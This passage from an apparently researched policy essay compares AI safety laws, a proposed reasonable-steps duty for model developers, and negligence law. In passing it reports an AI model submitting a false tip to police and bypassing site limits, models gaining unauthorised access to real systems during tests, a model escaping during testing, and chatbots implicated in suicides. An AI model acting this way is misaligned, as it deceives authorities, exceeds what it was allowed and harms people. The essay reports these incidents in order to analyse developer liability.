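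The tests can also diverge in the other direction. A niche model might have benefits of $1 billion and a remaining risk of $2 billion even after its developer has adopted every affordable safeguard. It would fail the bill's test, but a duty limited to reasonable steps might leave it on the market, unless withdrawing the model counted as a reasonable step.

Comparing a model's total benefits with its total risks is a poor way to decide whether the developer should do more. The more useful a model becomes, the more risk the test tolerates, even when the developer could remove some of that risk at little expense. The people who benefit also may not be the ones who bear the risk. There is still a case for looking at the total, since people accept medicines with serious side effects when they do enough good, and a regulator shouldn't ban a very useful model over a small risk.

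The result would also depend heavily on how an assessor counted the benefits. The definition doesn't specify whether "anticipated benefits" means everything people do with the model or only what they couldn't do without it. If customers could switch to a rival's model that was nearly as good, withdrawing this one might cost them only $1 billion of the $50 billion. On the narrower count, the benefits would then be less than the $2 billion risk. A duty about the next safeguard mostly avoids this question, because the assessor needs to know only how much the safeguard would cost, how much usefulness it would take away, and how much risk it would remove.

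### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft of a broader "Great American AI Act", released by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill on 23 July 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill had three sponsors from each party.

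The bill has not become law and is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for the committee to consider it in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week Trahan and another Democrat, Don Beyer, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

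Bills that the present Congress hasn't passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Half of the bill's sponsors are Democrats, so a new version seems quite likely, but its definition of acceptable mitigation could change.

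Whether a new version displaces state law will matter a lot. The sponsors' announcement, republished by Capitol Releases, presents the bill as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in those three areas, which cover most of what SB 53 and the laws modeled on it do. Safeguards aren't on the list, so a state could argue that it may still require developers to take reasonable steps to reduce risk, as long as it doesn't also require them to publish reports or hire auditors. A developer would reply that such a law conflicts with the federal scheme, and it isn't clear who would win.

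### What the laws leave out about cost

| Law | Who is covered | Mitigation owed | What triggers review | Is the cost of mitigation mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Yearly framework review; new report for a new or substantially modified model | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Whatever the framework promises | Yearly framework review | No |
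| Illinois SB 315 | Same lines as California | Whatever the framework promises | As in California, plus a yearly audit | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Yearly re-evaluation of safeguards | No, but "reasonable" could include it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Mitigate systemic risk; under the code, to a level the developer defines and the regulator can dispute | Yearly, and after changes, incidents or signs that the framework is inadequate | Not in Article 55 |
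| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 operations; benefit test for very large developers | Benefits should outweigh catastrophic risk, but no express duty to reach that level | Reports at least every six months; new information, capabilities or changes | No, only the model's benefits |

None of these texts has a defense like undue hardship. Under the state laws, that absence hardly matters to a developer, because a company that writes its own framework can leave out any safeguard it finds too expensive and doesn't have to give anyone the figures. Johns Hopkins had to defend in court its estimate of what an interpreter would cost, but an AI developer in California can reject a monitoring system as too expensive without telling anyone that it considered one.

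In Europe the missing limit could hurt the developer, because a duty to mitigate systemic risk, read literally, never excuses a developer from doing more on grounds of expense. The Commission would still have to follow the general EU principle of proportionality, so it couldn't demand a ruinously expensive safeguard for a trivial gain. But that limit on the regulator doesn't establish how much a developer should spend when it chooses safeguards on its own, or what evidence it should keep if it decides that one costs too much.

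## What would a reasonable steps duty for a deployed model say?

The AI statutes leave open how much a developer should do, and disability law suggests a test for deciding this. The clause below illustrates one way to write that test. It is not the text of any statute or bill.

> (1) A developer that knows or ought to know that its deployed model poses a substantial risk of serious harm must take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. (2) The developer may refuse a step only if it proves that the cost is clearly disproportionate to the benefit or that the step would cause undue hardship. (3) Users, researchers and the regulator may propose steps, and the developer must give written reasons for refusing one. (4) The developer must reconsider when the model, its uses, the known risks or the available safeguards materially change. (5) If an unacceptable risk remains, the developer must restrict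 or withdraw the model, whatever the hardship.

Lines 1 to 4 adapt rules from disability law. Line 5 has no equivalent there, because an employer that proves undue hardship can simply refuse.

### When the duty starts

The British test of what an employer knows or ought to know carries over easily to AI. But the developer has to know that a model makes some harm more likely, perhaps by very little, which is less definite than knowing that a staircase stops a wheelchair user.

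The word "substantial" would also need a new meaning. The Equality Act defines it as more than minor or trivial. Nearly every general-purpose model would pose a substantial risk under that definition, since somebody can do harm with it. For AI, it would be better to judge risk by probability and severity together. A one in 10,000 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack is plausibly a substantial risk, but the same chance of a rude email isn't.

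A developer might argue, with some support, that it could not have foreseen a particular misuse. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A court that measured a developer against common practice would therefore expect very little of it. It would be better to ask what the developer could have found out with modest effort, starting with the information it already held.

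### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

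The clause might not cover this incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and one false tip in a spam folder probably isn't serious harm. The model was also doing an internal task, not working for a customer. That matters less, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) had introduced the model nine months earlier, and a duty attached to a deployed model should apply whoever is using it. Even if the clause doesn't cover this incident, a court would have to ask the same questions about knowledge after a much worse one.

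Anthropic probably ought to have seen the risk before the task began. It had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. So somebody had already thought about what the model might do on real websites, and a model that visits enough of them will come across a form whose submission has real consequences. Banning form submissions or using copies of the pages would have been easy.

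After 18 July, the evidence was in Anthropic's logs. It makes more sense to say that a developer ought to know what a reasonable search of its logs would have found than to treat an unread log as actual knowledge. If an unread log counted as actual knowledge, Anthropic would have known about the tip as soon as the model sent it, and a developer that kept no logs would be better off than one that kept good ones.

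Such a search can be very large. Anthropic had learned that summer that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which would take a person more than 900 years to read at one a minute without a break. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

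Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a technology blog, says that Anthropic began its review with the cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" tasks like the web page task until last. It was sensible to start with the most dangerous tests. But Anthropic had publicly disclosed the first three break-ins on 30 July, and the web page task put a model on live websites by design, so Anthropic should have done a quick check of that task before 28 September. Novaknown, citing press reports, says that Anthropic's agents submitted 19 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in August. An earlier check, followed by a ban on submitting forms, might have prevented some of them.

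Anthropic had actual knowledge from 28 September. According to Novaknown, the police say Anthropic stopped the test that day and added a check for future tests, but it took another nine days to tell them. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. A short warning would have taken almost no effort, so those nine days are harder to defend than the ten weeks before them.

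Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also said technology companies must take "all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems sending false information to law enforcement. That is close to a reasonable steps duty, but it has no cost limit. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

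### Choosing a step

Once a developer knows about a risk, somebody has to suggest what to do about it. A disabled worker who goes to court has to identify a change that looks reasonable, at least in outline. Under line 3, users, researchers and the regulator could do the same. A researcher who gets past a filter can show that it fails, and may be able to suggest a fix without knowing how the developer built the filter. Someone who can only describe the problem should still be able to report it, and the developer would then have to look for a solution itself, as in *Humphrey*.

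An employer usually hears from one worker at a time, but a developer could receive many proposals at once. If one in 10,000 of its 100 million users made a proposal each year (the figures are invented), it would have 10,000 proposals to answer. Many would be similar, so the developer could answer them in groups. It could send a standard reply to anyone who gave no evidence of a risk.

An attacker could also propose a safeguard just to learn from the refusal that the developer doesn't have it. The developer should therefore give its full reasons for refusing to the regulator and a shorter version to the person who made the proposal.

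The step also has to be effective, but under line 1, it only has to reduce the risk, so a partial measure can count. Taking a partial measure doesn't end the duty if a better one is also reasonable. This follows the British rule for service providers, not the American rule for employers.

### Refusing a step

Line 2 requires the developer to prove undue hardship, as American courts require of employers. It goes further by requiring the developer to prove that the cost is disproportionate, because the public cannot find out what a safeguard costs.

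This could be unfair to developers when nobody knows how well a safeguard works. A developer that had to prove the benefit was small would lose every such case, however speculative the safeguard. So the person proposing a step, or the regulator, should first have to produce some evidence that it would reduce the risk. A decent chance of success should be enough, as it was for the four-week trial in *Rentokil*. The developer would then have to prove what the step costs and why that is too much.

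The clause leaves out the essential functions rule, which a developer could exploit by defining its product broadly. Instead, it counts lost usefulness as a reason against taking a step. Refusing every chemistry question would make the model much less useful to students and chemists, whereas refusing detailed questions about making nerve agents would reduce its usefulness far less.

Reasons recorded at the time of a refusal can affect whether it is upheld, as the two deaf drivers' cases showed. Under line 3, a developer would have to record the estimated cost, how it reached the estimate, what benefit it expected and which cheaper alternatives it considered. It should record these when it makes the decision, because a company that writes its reasons after an incident can choose whichever ones look best.

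### Reopening the question

A refusal should stand until something important changes, or the same person could propose the same step every week. Line 4 covers changes to the model, such as new tools or further training, and changes in how people use it. It also covers new evidence of risk, for example when a researcher finds a way round a filter.

The reference to available safeguards may be the most useful part of line 4 for AI, because their cost can fall quickly. But prices often fall without any single event that would prompt a review. Regulations could therefore require developers to reconsider steps they have refused as too expensive at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months.

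A review can favour the developer. If better tests showed that a model gave novices no real help with weapons, the developer could drop a safeguard it had added as a precaution.

### The same safeguard at two prices

Safeguard classifiers, the filters meant to keep a model from helping with weapons, became much cheaper between 2025 and 2026. Anthropic published its first version in January 2025, in Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers*. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

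A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor. It starts with a linear probe, a simple check on signals the main model already computes as it writes, so the check adds very little computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of queries.

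The successor needs 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation cost about as much to run as the January 2025 version, the successor adds about 0.8% to the cost of running the model (3.5% of 23.7%). This is only an estimate, because the two older systems were not identical. The previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the January 2025 version.

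Anthropic's researchers have disagreed about whether the extra compute and refusals caused by the 2025 classifiers were acceptable. Sharma and colleagues called the extra compute moderate and the classifiers practically viable, while Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the compute and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year running a model that handles 10 billion conversations, each refusal loses $1 of value, and the classifiers guard against an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. (These figures are invented.) For simplicity, the classifiers count as reasonable if their benefit at least equals their cost.

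| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $474 million | $17 million |
| Value lost to refusals | $38 million | $5 million |
| Total yearly cost | $512 million | $22 million |
| Share of the risk it must remove if the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100 | 51% | 2% |
| Share of the risk it must remove if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 | more than 100% | 22% |

At the 2025 price, whether a reasonable steps duty would require the classifiers depends on how likely the attack is. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 100 would require them if they removed about half of the risk, while someone who put it at 1 in 1,000 would reject them even if they worked perfectly. Nobody can settle that disagreement with much confidence, so a developer could reasonably argue either side.

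At the 2026 price, both people would require the classifiers unless they thought the classifiers hardly worked. A developer that refused to use them and disputed only the danger would have to show that the chance of an attack was below about 1 in 4,500. It might also plead undue hardship, but that would be difficult because the classifiers' price is only 0.8% of running costs.

The classifiers seem to work. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the 2026 version and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found three or four on average, and if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence that the new version is cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is safer, but the case for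 requiring it depends only on it working about as well as the old one.

A developer that refused to use the full system in 2025 might still have had a duty to take a smaller step, just as the nightclub that won't turn up its lights must look for another way to help its waiter. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's systems from 2025 first run a quick check for sensitive topics such as biology, and apply a more compute-intensive classifier only where necessary.

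Under line 4, the same developer would have had to reconsider its refusal once the cheaper design appeared in January 2026. It could fairly point out that, on top of the running cost, it would have to pay to train and test its own probes, because each probe reads the internal signals of one particular model. A small company might be able to prove that this would cause undue hardship, but a company that spends $2 billion a year running a model would struggle to do so.

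### Nobody in particular to protect

A disabled worker can say whether a change has helped, and can bring a claim if the employer does nothing. But people at risk from a model can't tell whether a filter has made a biological attack less likely, and may not find out that it failed until an attack happens.

The best reply is that Britain's anticipatory duty doesn't depend on an identified claimant either. But anyone who sues must still show personal disadvantage, which Finnigan could not, and nobody can show this about an attack that hasn't happened. A duty for AI developers therefore needs researchers and a regulator to do some of what a disabled claimant would do. Their tests of a developer's safeguards would take the place of a worker's report that a new chair helps.

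The people who lose from a safeguard are also hard to identify. In the invented example, the 2026 classifiers refuse 5 million conversations a year, some of which would come from biology students with innocent questions. The developer has a commercial reason to speak up for these students because they are its customers, but nobody has a similar financial reason to speak up for the public.

Disability accommodations and AI safeguards also differ morally. Disability law protects a person's equal access to work and services, and some lawyers object to weighing that access against money. Mark Weber's view that courts should leave the benefit out of the calculation makes sense for a worker who would otherwise be shut out of a job. It is less persuasive for AI safeguards, which spread small reductions in risk over millions of people. In this respect, a safeguard classifier looks more like a crash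 barrier than a wheelchair ramp, and governments routinely compare costs and benefits when they decide how much to spend on safer roads.

### When the developer can't afford the step

If Johns Hopkins had proved undue hardship, Lauren Searls would have gone without the job, a serious but limited loss. When an AI developer proves hardship, the danger from its model remains, and it falls largely on people who never agreed to it.

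Disability law doesn't require steps that would cause hardship, but in the risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, mitigation continues "until acceptability is reached". Line 5 combines the two by letting hardship excuse a developer from adding a safeguard, but not from withdrawing an unacceptably dangerous model from the market.

The hardship defence would still matter for risks that are substantial but not unacceptable. Suppose the law treated a yearly chance of mass casualties above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable and a chance below 1 in 100,000 as too small to count (these figures are also invented). Between those levels, a developer would have to take reasonable steps, but could refuse any that caused undue hardship. Above 1 in 1,000, it would have to reduce the risk or limit access to the model. Someone other than the developer would have to set these levels, or line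 5 would be no stronger than a promise in a Californian framework.

Many developers have already accepted part of this idea. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of them set conditions for halting deployment plans if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are in place. But delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses rely on, and a sudden withdrawal could itself cause harm. A developer should usually restrict the model first, for example by limiting a risky feature to users whose identity it has checked. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it cut web access for its evaluations without withdrawing the model.

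Customers who lose one model may switch to an equally dangerous one from a rival. This is a good reason to apply the duty to every large developer at once, but doing so doesn't help much if the alternative is a model that anyone can download.

### Once the weights are public

Lines 4 and 5 would achieve very little for models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't control or recall the copies.

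For models whose weights are published, nearly the whole duty has to apply before release. The clause would also need to require the developer to take any reasonable step before publishing the weights if it could not take that step effectively afterwards. One such step is removing dangerous material from the training data. Another is first offering the model as a service for several months and studying how people misuse it.

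The same evidence could then justify selling access to a model but not publishing its weights. A developer that runs a model as a service can start with lighter safeguards and add more if they fail, but it can't do that once the weights are public.

Line 1 covers only substantial risks, so it would not require developers of open models to rule out every future misuse. No developer can do that, so such a requirement would amount to a ban, as supporters of open models might point out. A ban would be a serious loss, because researchers and small companies benefit from models they can run and change themselves. A court should also ask how much danger a release adds to what people can already download. If several similar models are available, one more may add very little. The duty would therefore be most demanding for the first developer to publish a model with a dangerous new ability.

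## How would it differ from negligence law?

Negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, as it does everyone whose conduct foreseeably endangers others. It is part of tort law, which lets people who suffer a wrong sue for compensation. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in America. Legislators could fairly ask why they should add a reasonable steps duty.

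Both duties involve weighing much the same things. But courts mostly use negligence law to decide who pays after somebody gets hurt, whereas the clause would let a researcher or regulator propose a safeguard beforehand and get an answer.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the family sues the developer for negligence, they have to prove four things:

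1. Duty: the developer owed the patient a duty of care. Courts usually accept this for foreseeable physical injury, but they are more cautious when someone else's crime caused it.
2. Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
3. Causation: the patient would have lived if the developer had taken more care, and the death was not too remote a consequence.
4. Loss: the family suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

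This family's claim could easily fail on causation. The developer might argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model or written the software without help. Under the clause, it would be enough that the model posed a substantial risk and that a reasonable step would reduce it, so nobody would have to prove what one criminal would have done.

On breach, courts consider how likely and how severe the harm was and how burdensome the precaution would have been, as Fathom, an AI policy organisation, explains. Judge Learned Hand turned these factors into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

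B < P × L.

The formula assumes that the precaution removes the risk. Most AI safeguards only lower it, so B should be compared with L times the reduction in P. Judges seldom put real numbers into the formula, and Posner and Calabresi didn't use any in the disability cases.

### When the whole industry does too little

Hand had already ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that following an industry's usual practice can be negligent. In 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Very few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

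Negligence law addresses the weakness of judging AI developers against one another, because a court could find a whole industry negligent for leaving out a cheap and effective filter. The clause should likewise treat common practice only as evidence of what is reasonable.

Courts treat written technical standards similarly. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed 107 reported cases that discussed industry standards, many of them about machinery, vehicles and electrical equipment. A party almost never won solely by complying with a standard and rarely lost solely by breaking one. In a maritime case against an electricity company, for example, the court treated both an industry safety code and the company's internal standards as evidence of what care required. The court gave more weight to an Army Corps of Engineers permit because the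 permit had legal force.

A developer's frontier AI framework is an internal standard too, so following it probably wouldn't protect the developer from a negligence claim. Breaking it could count against the developer, perhaps heavily in California, where SB 53 makes the framework binding. This gives developers another reason to promise little in their frameworks.

Some states are exceptions. Pennsylvania's courts exclude evidence of compliance from some product liability cases because they think it distracts the jury from the product itself. By contrast, Hurwitz and Lu describe a Michigan statute that made compliance an almost complete defence for makers of federally approved drugs. A legislature can therefore turn a standard into a safe harbour, but courts rarely do so on their own.

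Hurwitz and a research assistant found the survey's cases by keyword search. ChatGPT wrote a first draft of the survey from their summaries and outline, and Hurwitz revised it. So the survey is better evidence of a broad pattern than of how often courts do any particular thing.

Some of the cases concern standards issued after the event. One court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. Another let an expert use a later standard to show that a more stable lift had been feasible. By the same reasoning, the cheap safeguard classifiers of January 2026 would not prove that a developer should have known about the design in mid-2025, but they might help show that the design was possible then.

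### Warnings and updates after a sale

Negligence law can also require a company to act after it sells a product. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, set out when a seller must warn people or recall a product in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A seller that knows or should know of a substantial risk must warn people if it can identify them, they probably don't know about the risk, a warning can reach them effectively, and the risk is great enough to justify the effort. The duty to recall is much narrower. A seller is generally liable only if it fails to carry out a recall the government ordered, or carelessly carries out one it started voluntarily.

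A duty to warn works better for a faulty ladder than for an AI model. Once warned, the ladder's owner can stop using it. But if a model helps people make nerve agents, the developer can't usefully warn the potential victims, and warning users might attract people who want to make such weapons.

A developer that sells access to a model differs from the ladder company because it is still providing the model. A court could ask whether it was reasonable to keep providing it without a newly available filter, and wouldn't need a special rule about old products. A developer that published the weights looks more like the ladder company. The law is unsettled, though. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

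The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, as long as supplying them was within its control.

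Suppose a company releases a model in 2027, and six months later learns that the model recommends a dangerous drug combination. The company could send out a fix but doesn't, and a user ends up in hospital. The company can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the interaction on release day. The directive makes the company pay for the injury, although strictly it doesn't oblige the company to supply the fix.

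The directive has gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to certain property and data, so a city could not recover the cost of responding to an attack. Models on sale before 9 December 2026 generally stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them. It is also unclear when a model counts as defective because a criminal got past its filters. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but it has no separate defence that a fix would have cost too much.

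### The chatbot injury suits

Most of the early American suits concern chatbots and vulnerable people. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother's claims against Character.AI and Google go ahead. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after becoming attached to a role-playing chatbot. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but Conway said they had not explained why a language model's output was speech, according to Reuters (Brittain, 2025). The negligence claim survived because the mother alleged that the developers knew about the risks and released the product anyway. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and four others, so no jury decided whether they had been careless.

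In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brings together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. OpenAI wanted that suit to wait for a state case about her death, but the judge doubted that the state case would settle everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

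These rulings are about procedure and give little guidance on how much care is enough. OpenAI's defences better show what the courts will have to decide. One is causation, which OpenAI raises in a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. In its answer, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it.

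Another defence is that the developer owed no duty. After the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also asked the court to dismiss three suits over the same shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

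A court has ordered one safeguard in advance. In April 2026 a woman in California sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Keeping the account locked looks a lot like a reasonable step, but the order depended on an identifiable person being in danger from one identifiable user.

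*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, and that private claimants filed five more suits that week. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They could win on that claim without a court deciding how safe a chatbot has to be. Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

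As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer took reasonable care. Fathom thinks verdicts will come too late to be useful, because a jury may have to judge decisions made years earlier in a field that has since changed completely. That seems right for technical choices, such as which tests to run, but a verdict about a company that ignored a known danger would probably stay useful longer.

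### The case for negligence, with two changes

Many legal scholars want to replace negligence with stricter rules for AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it is so general. Product liability law covers things that companies sell or distribute, so it may not cover stolen weights, many open releases, or a model that escapes while its developer is testing it, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026. Negligence can cover all of these because it always depends on whether the developer behaved reasonably.

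But negligence law does not compensate every kind of harm. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, and they are similarly cautious about purely emotional harm. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot seems to give market tips. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips can't sue the trader, and under current doctrine the defrauded customer is in the same position.

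Ramakrishnan's first change would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The customer could then sue over the fraud. A general duty to avoid financial or emotional harm would go too far, because people attached to an old model might sue the developer for retiring it.

The second change would make negligence easier to prove. When a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family may struggle to show which decision inside the company was careless. They need expert witnesses, and many of the best-qualified experts have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find the developer negligent from the model's behaviour alone, if that behaviour was clearly a malfunction. Courts already allow something similar for ordinary products that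 fail in obvious ways.

This is a sensible response to the imbalance in knowledge, but a jury might give too much weight to one terrible conversation. As in *Lambeth*, the developer should be able to answer with evidence of why the failure happened and how its system usually performs. The clause would give the developer a reason to keep that evidence, since the developer would already have to justify its refusals in writing.

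Ramakrishnan also thinks tort law creates bad incentives that judges can't remove. A developer that searches for harm may find evidence that victims can use against it in court. Anthropic's search of its transcripts was useful to the public, but a cautious lawyer might have advised against it. The clause's "ought to know" test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because victims could also use the developer's written reasons in court. Legislators could keep those reasons out of compensation suits, but victims might then lose their best evidence.

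Liability also has little effect on a company that can't pay. A developer facing a ruinous claim might even take bigger risks, because more liability would cost it nothing and a successful new model might save it. For these reasons, Ramakrishnan now thinks AI needs regulation before harm occurs as well as liability afterwards. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that stricter regulation might be premature. He changed his mind because dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge.

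### One safeguard, four cost limits

The choice of law also affects how much a developer has to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs $400 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.2% (all the figures are invented). If that loss consisted entirely of deaths, valued at about $13 million each as American transport regulators do, it would represent about 7,700 lives. The expected saving is

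(0.005 − 0.002) × $100 billion = $300 million a year.

One developer earns $30 billion a year and another earns $600 million.

| Test | What it compares | $30 billion developer | $600 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | $400 million cost, $300 million saving | May refuse | May refuse |
| Gross disproportion | Cost is 1.33 times the saving | Probably must act | Probably must act |
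| Undue hardship | Cost is 1.3% or 67% of revenue | Probably must act | May refuse |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Total benefits, $500 million of existing risk | Passes without acting if benefits exceed $500 million | Benefit test does not apply |

The Hand formula doesn't require the safeguard because it costs $100 million more than it is expected to save. A good argument for this result is that the developer might prevent more harm by spending the money on something else. But the formula would require the safeguard if the loss were $135 billion instead of $100 billion, or if the safeguard cut the chance of it by slightly more than 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

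British safety law allows for this by favouring precaution. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Board had a statutory defence if it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the collapse. The Court of Appeal held that the Board had to show that the sacrifice needed to avoid the risk was in "gross disproportion" to it. The Board failed to show this, and the miner's widow won.

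There is no fixed ratio of cost to benefit at which a safeguard's cost becomes grossly disproportionate. For nuclear plants, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used ratios of about 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones. A cost of 1.33 times the benefit is well below both, so a British court would probably expect the developer to adopt the safeguard.

The clause's "clearly disproportionate" limit probably lies between the two tests, and 1.33 doesn't look clearly disproportionate either. The larger developer would then have to adopt the safeguard, because 1.3% of revenue is unlikely to be an undue hardship, but the smaller one could refuse.

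Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the larger developer might not need the safeguard. The model's existing risk is 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million a year, and a model that brings in billions probably has benefits worth more than that.

The tests can also give a different answer when a safeguard's parts are assessed separately. Suppose half of the $400 million pays for a filter that saves $270 million, and the other half pays for extra monitoring that saves only $30 million. The Hand formula requires the filter but not the whole package. The monitoring costs nearly seven times what it saves, so it might fail the British test too. A regulator should look at each part separately, because otherwise a developer could avoid a worthwhile safeguard by bundling it with an unjustified one.

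### What this means for small developers

The Hand formula and the British test take little or no account of what a company can afford. A mining company that is short of money must still support the roof of its mine. Under the British test, the smaller developer would likewise have to spend two-thirds of its revenue on one safeguard, and would probably have to stop offering the model. This is harsh, but the public faces the same danger whichever company runs the model.

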